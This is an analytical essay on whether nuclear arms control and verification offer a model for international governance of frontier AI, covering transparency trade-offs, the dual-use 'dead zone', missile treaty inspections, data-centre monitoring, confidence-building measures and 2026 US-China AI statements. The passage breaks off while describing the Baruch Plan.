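# Arms control as a model for governing frontier AI, and the alternatives

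## What arms control needs from a technology

Arms control means agreed limits between states on having, testing, deploying or using a military capability. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties, and many people now want something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a counterpart to the American regulator of nuclear plants. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to the IAEA, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which takes the opposite view. Gibbons (2026),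 in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty others.

### A bargain between enemies

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) gives the most widely used definition of arms control, calling it an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy" (quoted in Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Schelling and Halperin reason that rivals are never in pure conflict, because both sides gain if they avoid a war that neither wants, hold down the cost and risk of competing in arms, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Even governments that deeply distrust each other can therefore have something to agree on. They need not agree to disarm, and Schelling's article *The Future of Arms Control* treats it as an open question whether arsenals shrink at all.

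Krepon also collected definitions from the same years that did not prevail. Robert Bowie's covered every agreement between states to limit their current or potential military capabilities, which is broad enough to include AI. Donald Brennan wanted arms control to remove more danger than its own measures introduce. Later research on inspections depends on this comparison.

Whether a common interest exists is a political question, and people disagree about the answer for frontier AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. According to an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, slowing everyone else down works to China's advantage, because China trails in foundation models and in the hardware to run them. Daley (2026), in *Proving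 the Negative*, makes the answer depend on how long a lead lasts, which nobody knows. If a lead is likely to be temporary, both powers gain from early warning of what the other is doing, but if a large enough lead is permanent and decisive, the leader has little reason to accept any monitoring.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) places the success of arms control agreements on a spectrum. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention has violators, and other treaties held for a time before collapsing, but partly successful agreements can still improve stability and reduce suffering.

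### Scarcity, visibility and state control

Even if governments have a common interest in arms control, they still have to agree on something they can limit and then check that the other side is keeping to the limit. Nuclear weapons had features that helped with both.

Scarcity was one feature that made nuclear weapons easier to control. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that the plants that make them are typically large, few in number and slow. Negotiators can therefore limit the weapon by limiting the material, and inspectors have few sites to visit. The plants' slowness matters as much as their rarity because it gives other governments time to react once they notice something.

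Inspectors are less necessary when a technology is easy to see. If a government can use satellites or spies to count the objects a treaty limits, it can verify the limit without its rival's help. Negotiators can then write the limit in terms both sides can measure, such as a number of ships or launchers.

The government that signs an arms control agreement also owns the arsenal, so it can carry out its promise by giving orders. In the United States, as Gibbons notes, the President alone decides on a nuclear launch. Private ownership makes a promise harder to carry out, but it can make inspections easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman observe that inspections threaten a country less when civilian firms with no security role own the sites, since military plants and bases hold other secrets that inspectors might learn.

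### Monitoring that assures without exposing

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could often reach the same political settlement for less money by agreeing not to arm. Coe and Vaynman argue that they don't because inspectors would see too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always relieve that fear by letting inspectors in.

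They put this in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. The first state will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, and also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheater can secure once armed, V is what it gets if the deal breaks down, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

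Solving for τ gives a minimum level of monitoring, called the transparency requirement. It is higher when a state can arm quickly or when arming successfully would greatly shift the balance of power. A ban on all nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a cap of one hundred. Monitoring also has a maximum level, called the security requirement, above which the watching state learns so much that it would do better to exploit the knowledge than to honour the deal. Where outside observation alone cannot reach the minimum, a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

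The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which is reasonable for a missile plant but much less obviously so for software.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is a stark example of a government resisting inspections that threatened its leader's safety. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction concerned sites tied to Saddam's own safety. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting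 Saddam. He had reason to fear inspections because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory for commercial planes could switch to bombers and only someone inside could tell. Inspections of that kind were feasible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War and even the French admitted that the scheme had worked. But Britain refused to be inspected. Its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of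 the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspections revealed the shortage.

As early as 1951, a CIA report noted that freer inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but put more American secrets at risk. Most of the limits the superpowers later agreed covered arms that each could watch from outside. Before they admitted inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they redesigned the inspections to expose less.

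These three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off is at least common. It is harder to say how often the trade-off decided the outcome, because the evidence is largely what officials believed and wrote. An official who opposes a treaty on other grounds has good reason to bring up espionage.

Coe and Vaynman also list factors that ease the trade-off. Better sensors let a state see more from outside. Open societies have less to lose from inspections because much about them is already public. Inspections also reveal less when the site holds few other secrets. A trusted third party can limit its reports to whether the state is complying, although a rival can infiltrate the third party, as happened in Iraq.

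### Twenty-four technologies and a dead zone

In 2023 Jane Vaynman returned to the subject with Tristan Volpe to ask which technologies make the problem severe. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree, so the label "dual-use" alone explains little. Vaynman and Volpe therefore split dual use into two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version is developed separately, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert a civilian item to military use. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much harm the monitoring does. An inspector who visits a civilian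 drone factory to look for armed drones will also learn about the country's other military drones and its manufacturers' trade secrets.

To test the idea, they examined 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Some changed character over time, so the data set has 29 cases. They graded each case as high or low on both dimensions and compared the grades with the record of negotiations.

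| | Niche: few uses | Ubiquitous: many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of a deal. | 16 cases, among them warships, aircraft and artillery. Many deals, with outside observation or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, among them nuclear and chemical technology. Deals are possible, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space since 1970. The "dead zone". |

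In the dead zone, a treaty needs close inspection, which gives away too much. The only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Space technology is the most persuasive case because it moved into the dead zone over time. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence had little trouble telling what Soviet ones were for, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on space. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to ban the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless.

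These findings also complicate the common belief that nuclear warheads suit arms control because they are visible. Long-range missiles are easy to tell from civilian rockets, at least since the superpowers moved them into silos and submarines while space launchers stayed on large open pads. But civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and a 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". States accepted IAEA inspections anyway because nuclear technology is niche, so a visitor to a reactor learns very little about the country's tanks, aircraft or radars. When West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage by inspectors, they worried only about nuclear secrets.

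The two studies, both co-written by Vaynman, explain one episode differently. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later. The earlier study attributes the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, and they cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that focuses on physical differences. The disagreement matters for newer technologies because better sensors might solve a monitoring problem but would do much less if weapons closely resemble civilian technology.

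The data warrant some caution because Vaynman and Volpe did the grading for their own theory, each dimension has only two values, and the dead zone rests on five cases. They also state that they isolate the effect of technology and leave aside power and domestic politics.

### Frontier AI under the same tests

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military systems will probably look like their civilian counterparts, with any sign of their purpose hidden in code, and AI will be part of so many other systems that governments will refuse to open it to inspection. They say efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges" and suggest setting rules for behaviour instead of capabilities, since other states can observe what an AI system does more easily than what it is. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

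A frontier model begins with a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips that produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers that anyone who has it can copy. Most users never have this file. They use the model through an application or a programming interface, and servers in a data centre run the model and send back its answers, a process called inference. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adds that developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release, so the version an inspector tests may differ from the one people use a month later.

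Private companies own frontier AI. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, notes that a few companies account for frontier development and that large neural networks are opaque even to their builders. Company heads decide when to release a model, and Gibbons quotes two analysts who find no nuclear equivalent to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* similarly objects that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules.

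Hickey, who works at OpenAI, applied Vaynman and Volpe's framework to each stage of a model's life and found ambiguity between civilian and military uses at every stage. The same chips can run climate simulations or war plans. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one tuned for commercial logistics could manage military supply. These models are general-purpose because switching between uses takes little effort. Hickey does see differences between the stages, though, and considers computing power the most promising input at which to draw a line.

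Daley reaches a similar view by comparing training clusters with missile silos and with biotechnology. A cluster is a physical industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply of chips, so outsiders have something to look for. But one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence work and the armed forces at once. A monitor who checks how it was used could also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Daley expects a loop in which the inspected side releases less data for fear of exposure, the other side responds to the gaps by asking for more access, and the new demand increases the fear. Better analysis tools don't break the loop, because the tools that find a hidden training run also extract more secrets from the permitted data.

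The dead-zone forecast is uncertain for two reasons. First, it extends the theory to a kind of technology that Vaynman and Volpe did not test, because they describe AI as an enabling technology and left enabling technologies, such as electricity, out of their data set. Second, they note that no agreements have limited the technologies they left out, but they attribute this partly to how little states would gain from restraint, and states may have more to gain from restraint in frontier AI.

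Inspectors need to distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology only when a treaty bans the first and permits the second. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would apply whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to work out what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers had a similar option in the 1930s. They could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been much easier to check but would have left the economy without lorries. A general limit on AI training would also restrict civilian uses, and it would not solve the disclosure problem, because inspectors would still have to look inside the data centres.

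### Two kinds of verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, but writers on AI often use the word for two different jobs. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes them. The IAEA does what the paper calls intra-state verification. It checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is civilian and tries to detect promptly any diversion of material that could be used in a weapon. Arms control treaties call for inter-state verification, in which the parties judge whether each other's behaviour fits the agreed limits. Inter-state verification has no standard form and can involve inspectors at a missile factory or a network of remote sensors that monitors for nuclear tests.

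People who propose an IAEA for AI usually want it to monitor the chips that train or run models inside a country. A deal between Washington and Beijing would also require each government to convince the other that it is complying. Because companies own the models, each government would probably have to know what its own companies are doing before it could promise anything about them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that independent auditors can, at least in principle, check constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. But an audit that satisfies a regulator at home may not convince a rival power, which would also have to trust the auditor.

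Panda and McKeon also think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, with technology secondary. Coe and Vaynman argue instead that domestic politics blocks agreements only because the trade-off is usually severe, which lets hawks demand more intrusive monitoring than the other side could safely accept. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a tool that proves compliance and reveals nothing else would change the politics, whereas on Panda and McKeon's view, better monitoring tools for AI will achieve little until governments want an agreement.

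### What the analogy is for

People also draw on nuclear arrangements in ways other than copying them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons from the nuclear field for AI. The studies cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. They regularly mention the objections that AI is intangible, that it changes quickly, that private firms lead its development, and that the world has no shared view of its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

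Hatz finds that much of this work does not depend on close similarity. Some of it borrows vocabulary, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power's ability to attack the other's AI infrastructure deters either from trying to dominate. Other studies use the nuclear record as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan that froze one country's lead in AI could be rejected for the same reason. Differences between the two fields can be as informative here as similarities, because they can show that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

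The history also makes bold proposals easier to defend. Niels Bohr took the idea of international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, and for a few years after the war governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the most dangerous nuclear activities. These plans failed, but someone who now suggests an international monopoly over the largest computing clusters can point out that serious people have considered equally bold ideas before.

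Hatz's selection of studies probably favors the analogy a little. The review excluded work that discusses the comparison without engaging a nuclear case or theory, and work that makes no recommendation for AI, so most of the authors it covers had already decided that the comparison was worth their time. That makes it more significant that most of those who discuss an IAEA for AI also stress the model's limits, and many conclude that copying any single existing institution would be a mistake.

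## Test bans and missile treaties: limiting weapons that can be seen and counted

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument had come down to the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, while Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording. The number mattered because some tests could not be confirmed from a distance. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but an explosion underground mostly produces a tremor, which seismologists could not always tell from an earthquake. Inspectors had to visit the site to be certain, and they could also use the visit to spy.

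Under a quota, inspectors would visit only a few of the doubtful tremors each year. The quota would deter secret tests because a government planning one could not know which tremors the inspectors would choose. Seven visits would deter more than three, but no seismologist could calculate how much deterrence was enough. In Daley's account, each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and the two governments never agreed on one. The treaty the powers signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the one kind that needed inspectors. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but both countries went on to explode more nuclear devices after it than they had before.

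Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Instruments have known detection limits and false alarm rates, so technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide which remaining risks are tolerable and therefore what counts as "adequate" verification. One dispute in the test ban debate was over whether a country could hide an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the local geology, on whether engineers could dig and seal such a cavity, and on what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the technique and the consequences for a government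 that got caught. Both camps made technical claims, but technical evidence could not settle which standard to apply.

A limit on AI would start the same dispute. If governments had to declare large training runs, for instance, someone would have to decide what size of undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement by demanding a standard that no monitor can meet.

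Technical work done in advance can narrow such disputes. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which does cover underground tests. Panda and McKeon recommend that technical preparation also come first for AI, starting now even if a political opening seems unlikely. The precedent is mixed, because the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force, and Daley adds that experts working on AI cannot take two decades to finish.

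### Making missiles countable

The first agreements to limit long-range missiles did not use inspectors. In SALT I, concluded in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for these missiles, meaning silos in the ground and tubes in submarines. A silo takes a long time to dig and can't be moved, so a satellite that passes overhead often enough will find it. To check compliance, each side relied on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for the satellites and other equipment a state uses to watch another from outside. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or impede it by deliberate concealment.

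Satellite images showed how many silos each side had but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the agreement limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads. Both powers then fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these travelled on lorries, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. As Hickey describes, inspectors counted the missiles, examined serial numbers and watched the destruction, and by 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Because the ban was complete, a single missile was enough to prove a violation. It was harder to tell banned missiles from permitted ones, because the Soviet Union could keep its SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much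 like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors were therefore stationed permanently at the gates of the assembly plant in Votkinsk, where they checked anything leaving that was large enough to be a banned missile. They did not need to tour the plant, and Hickey thinks this kind of restraint was important to the treaty's success.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The United States said Russia had tested the missile after the inspections ended.

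New START, which took effect in 2011, combined all these tools and also counted warheads. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures on what they had and where. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and each government notified the other when it moved one or changed its status. Inspectors checked these figures on up to eighteen visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons.

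A hypothetical missile base shows how declarations, satellites and inspections work together. Its owner declares 40 silos, each holding one missile with one warhead. The other side's satellites can confirm the number of silos but not the number of warheads. Inspectors name the base they want to see only after they arrive in the country, and the base must then stop moving missiles. At the base, the hosts state how many warheads each missile carries. The inspectors pick one missile, and the crew exposes its front end so they can count the objects there. The hosts may cover the objects to hide their design. If the inspectors count two objects on a missile declared to carry one warhead, the declaration is false.

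One missile out of 40 may seem a thin sample. If the owner has secretly put a second warhead on m of the n missiles, and the inspectors choose at random on each of k visits, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If 10 of the 40 missiles carry extra warheads, one visit has a 25 percent chance of finding a violation. The chance rises to 68 percent with four visits and 94 percent with ten, spread over several years. If only one missile carries extra warheads, ten visits have a 22 percent chance of finding it. Inspections are therefore likely to catch large violations but miss small ones, which governments could accept because one extra warhead makes no difference to a balance of 1,550.

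Almost none of this system still operates. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the two main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the United States had enough weapons given China's nuclear build-up. It also doubts that a model made for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers. Counting worked for about a decade before political disputes ended it, so New START is better evidence that rivals can verify a limit than that they will keep it in place.

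### What a data centre shows from outside

A large data centre is about as easy to find as a missile silo, and its power supply indicates roughly how much computing it could do. But a silo has only one purpose, so a monitor learns most of what it needs by finding it, whereas a data centre that trains a new model looks the same from above as one that runs weather forecasts. To learn more, Daley writes, a monitor might ask about the inventory of chips, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, the network traffic and perhaps the training workload itself. Each of these would reveal more of the company's secrets than the one before.

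Counting models is an even greater problem. A missile is one object in one place, and destroying it leaves its owner with one fewer. A model's weights can run on one group of servers or on hundreds, and the number changes by the hour with demand. Inspectors who watched an engineer delete a model would not know whether copies remained elsewhere. The sampling argument is also weaker for models because it depends on small violations being harmless. One hidden warhead adds almost nothing to an arsenal, but one hidden copy of a banned model has all the capabilities the ban was meant to prevent. Daley makes a similar point about timing. If a regime detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

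This goes a little too far, since a copy needs hardware to run on. A government with one stolen or hidden file and few chips could not run the model on the scale of a large AI company. Chips are physical and countable, and proposals for a treaty on computing power are based on this. But models could improve under a fixed limit on training, just as the number of warheads grew under SALT I's fixed number of silos. Daley points out that better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and that reasoning models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without another training run.

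### Making AI easier to tell apart

Hickey argues that governments could make military AI somewhat easier to tell from civilian AI by steering military models towards narrow, specialised jobs. To some extent this was already happening when Hickey wrote in 2024. Drones used navigation models that had to run on small onboard computers, while commercial assistants ran in the cloud and handled general analysis. Hickey expected much less separation in military planning and in research, where a general model is useful to everyone.

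Hickey suggests measuring the problem by comparing progress in the two sectors. If civilian models improve by x percent and military capability improves by y percent as a result, a ratio y/x close to 1 means that a rival cannot treat civilian progress as harmless. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio low because models were too unreliable for most military work and armed forces had hardly adopted them. The ratio has probably risen since. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points to recent uses of AI tools on the battlefield in Ukraine and the Middle East.

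Another of Hickey's proposals is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". Under the original Open Skies Treaty, governments let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory and photograph military forces. In the digital version, they would let each other test their models, using set evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Allies could start, and rivals might join later. The parties could also agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can replicate themselves. Testing a model that is already public reveals few of its owner's secrets, because anyone can test it. Hickey acknowledges that evaluations vary in quality and can miss risks that nobody thought to test for, and that testers may be unable to tell whether the questions were in a model's training data. Governments will also hesitate to share results for models that they have tuned on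 material such as reconnaissance images.

Hickey also lists data centre inspections modelled on those under the INF Treaty, as an idea that needs more work before anyone can judge its feasibility. Inspecting weapons for the AI inside them looks worse, because engineers can replace the software after the inspectors leave. The same objection applies to the digital Open Skies, because a host with something to hide would give testers a different model from the one it uses. Serial numbers solved this problem for missiles, and AI models would need an equivalent that ties the tested version to the one in use.

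Hickey therefore considers limits on weapons platforms more workable than limits on models. A cap on a type of armed drone would limit the number of aircraft and leave the model unrestricted, so verifying it would be similar to verifying the INF Treaty. The cap would not address dangers that need no weapons platform, such as cyberattacks.

Perry World House also answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. It argues that what matters for military risks is how quickly armed forces adopt new tools. They do so slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that change over years rather than months. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. Both arguments are about AI in nuclear and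 military organisations, and are less useful for a new model that a company can offer to millions of customers on the day of its release.

### Rules for conduct

Some Cold War agreements did not require counting weapons because they limited what states did with them. In the summer of the test ban, Washington and Moscow also opened their hotline, a direct teletype link, because messages between their leaders had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet government could see American aircraft heading for the area but not why they were going there. President Johnson used the hotline to explain that they were going to the aid of the USS *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked.

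Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, want governments to concentrate on agreements of this kind. Their main precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required American and Soviet ships to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other and give notice of some hazardous activities. It did not limit the ships themselves, and Klyman and Piliero think this helped it last, because new naval technology did not make it obsolete. They suggest similar notices for dangerous AI incidents or the start of a large training run. Their second model is the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and also makes each government answerable for what its companies do in space. A similar rule would suit AI, where private firms do most of the work.

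They also cite the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and propose a similar joint statement on the use of AI in influence operations. The promise didn't require either country to give up its ability to hack, which the other couldn't have verified. But within three years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The attacker in a cyber operation usually denies involvement, and whoever runs an influence campaign can do the same. The naval agreement had a better chance of working, because when two ships nearly collide, both captains know it happened and have an interest in avoiding another near miss.

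The rivals also cooperated on safety in this period. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent anyone without authority from using a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. A state benefits when its enemy's weapons are harder to fire by accident, and it could also benefit from sharing some AI safety techniques with a rival.

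Lonergan classifies hotlines and notifications as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. Because these measures don't change the balance of power, they can work where arms control would fail, but they leave a country that fears its rival's AI with as much to fear as before.

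### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI several times in the autumn of 2026. According to Lonergan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other American officials used a meeting in New York before Xi's state visit in September to propose a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that a first dialogue had already taken place as part of the two countries' trade talks.

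After the visit both governments published written statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. Both statements commit the countries to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said that the next exchange would come "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". Separately, China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

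Neither commitment restricts anyone's AI. Lonergan says the September measures are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and would not slow innovation in either country. Bessent had said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert. The governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. A naval captain knows a near-collision when it happens, but a company may take weeks to work out why its model misbehaved and may not want a foreign government to hear about it.

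Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own appeal, although it records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for relations in general. It does not mention military AI. The two leaders appear to have been far apart on wider rules, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

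The strongest commitment reported from Shenzhen was made public orally. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He left the scope unclear, referring at one point to "any military decisions" that AI makes and at another only to "major military actions". The difference would determine whether the rule applies to a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

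In 2024 the two countries set a narrower precedent in writing, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in a statement that Lonergan quotes. Perry World House observes that governments have fairly easily disavowed letting an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon, though they have not formally committed to renouncing such uses. Such a promise is easy to make partly because no government wants to lose control of its own arsenal. It is also nearly impossible to check from outside, because a missile launched on an officer's decision looks the same as one launched by software. An officer who approved every software recommendation within seconds would still satisfy the wording of the promise.

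## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: controlling a scarce material

The missile treaties limited weapons that two governments already owned. Non-proliferation means preventing a capability from spreading to states or groups that do not yet have it, and in the early 1960s few experts expected this to work for the bomb. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that almost every other invention from the same decade as the bomb, including jet engines, radar and electronic computers, has spread throughout the world.

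People who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading are drawn to this record. How much they can learn from it depends on how much of the success came from the scarcity of bomb material rather than from politics.

### The plants between ore and bomb

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Power reactors typically run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 percent. Plutonium, the alternative, barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium by remote control, behind heavy shielding.

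Uranium ore is fairly common, and the knowledge of how to build a bomb stayed secret for only a few years. The bottleneck is the industrial plant needed to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, because a government with a good design still can't build a bomb without one of those materials.

The line between civil and military nuclear programmes is sharp for power stations but much less so for the plants that supply them. In 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that non-proliferation also benefits from this line, since power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. But enriching natural uranium to 4 percent takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. Some countries also separate plutonium to mix it into civilian fuel. This is why Vaynman and Volpe graded nuclear technology as hard to distinguish.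 Inspectors have to keep track of the material inside permitted plants, rather than simply look for a forbidden kind of plant.

### American ownership and the Baruch Plan

The United States first controlled fissile material by owning it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all such material in the country and to nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies could run the plants as contractors. The Act also made nuclear information secret by default and cut off access even for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. A second Act in 1954 let private firms commercialise the technology under a single federal regulator (de La Bruyère and Picarsic, 2025). The government kept title to the material for another ten years.

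The United States began with a government monopoly on nuclear technology and relaxed it in 1954 by allowing private companies to operate under licence. Frontier AI began in private hands, so licensing would be a new restriction on AI companies.

While Congress debated the 1946 bill, the Truman administration proposed that every country give up national ownership of nuclear plants. A committee that relied heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to detect bad intentions inside plants that governments were allowed to run. It proposed an international authority that would control the mines and operate every enrichment and plutonium plant, so that any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

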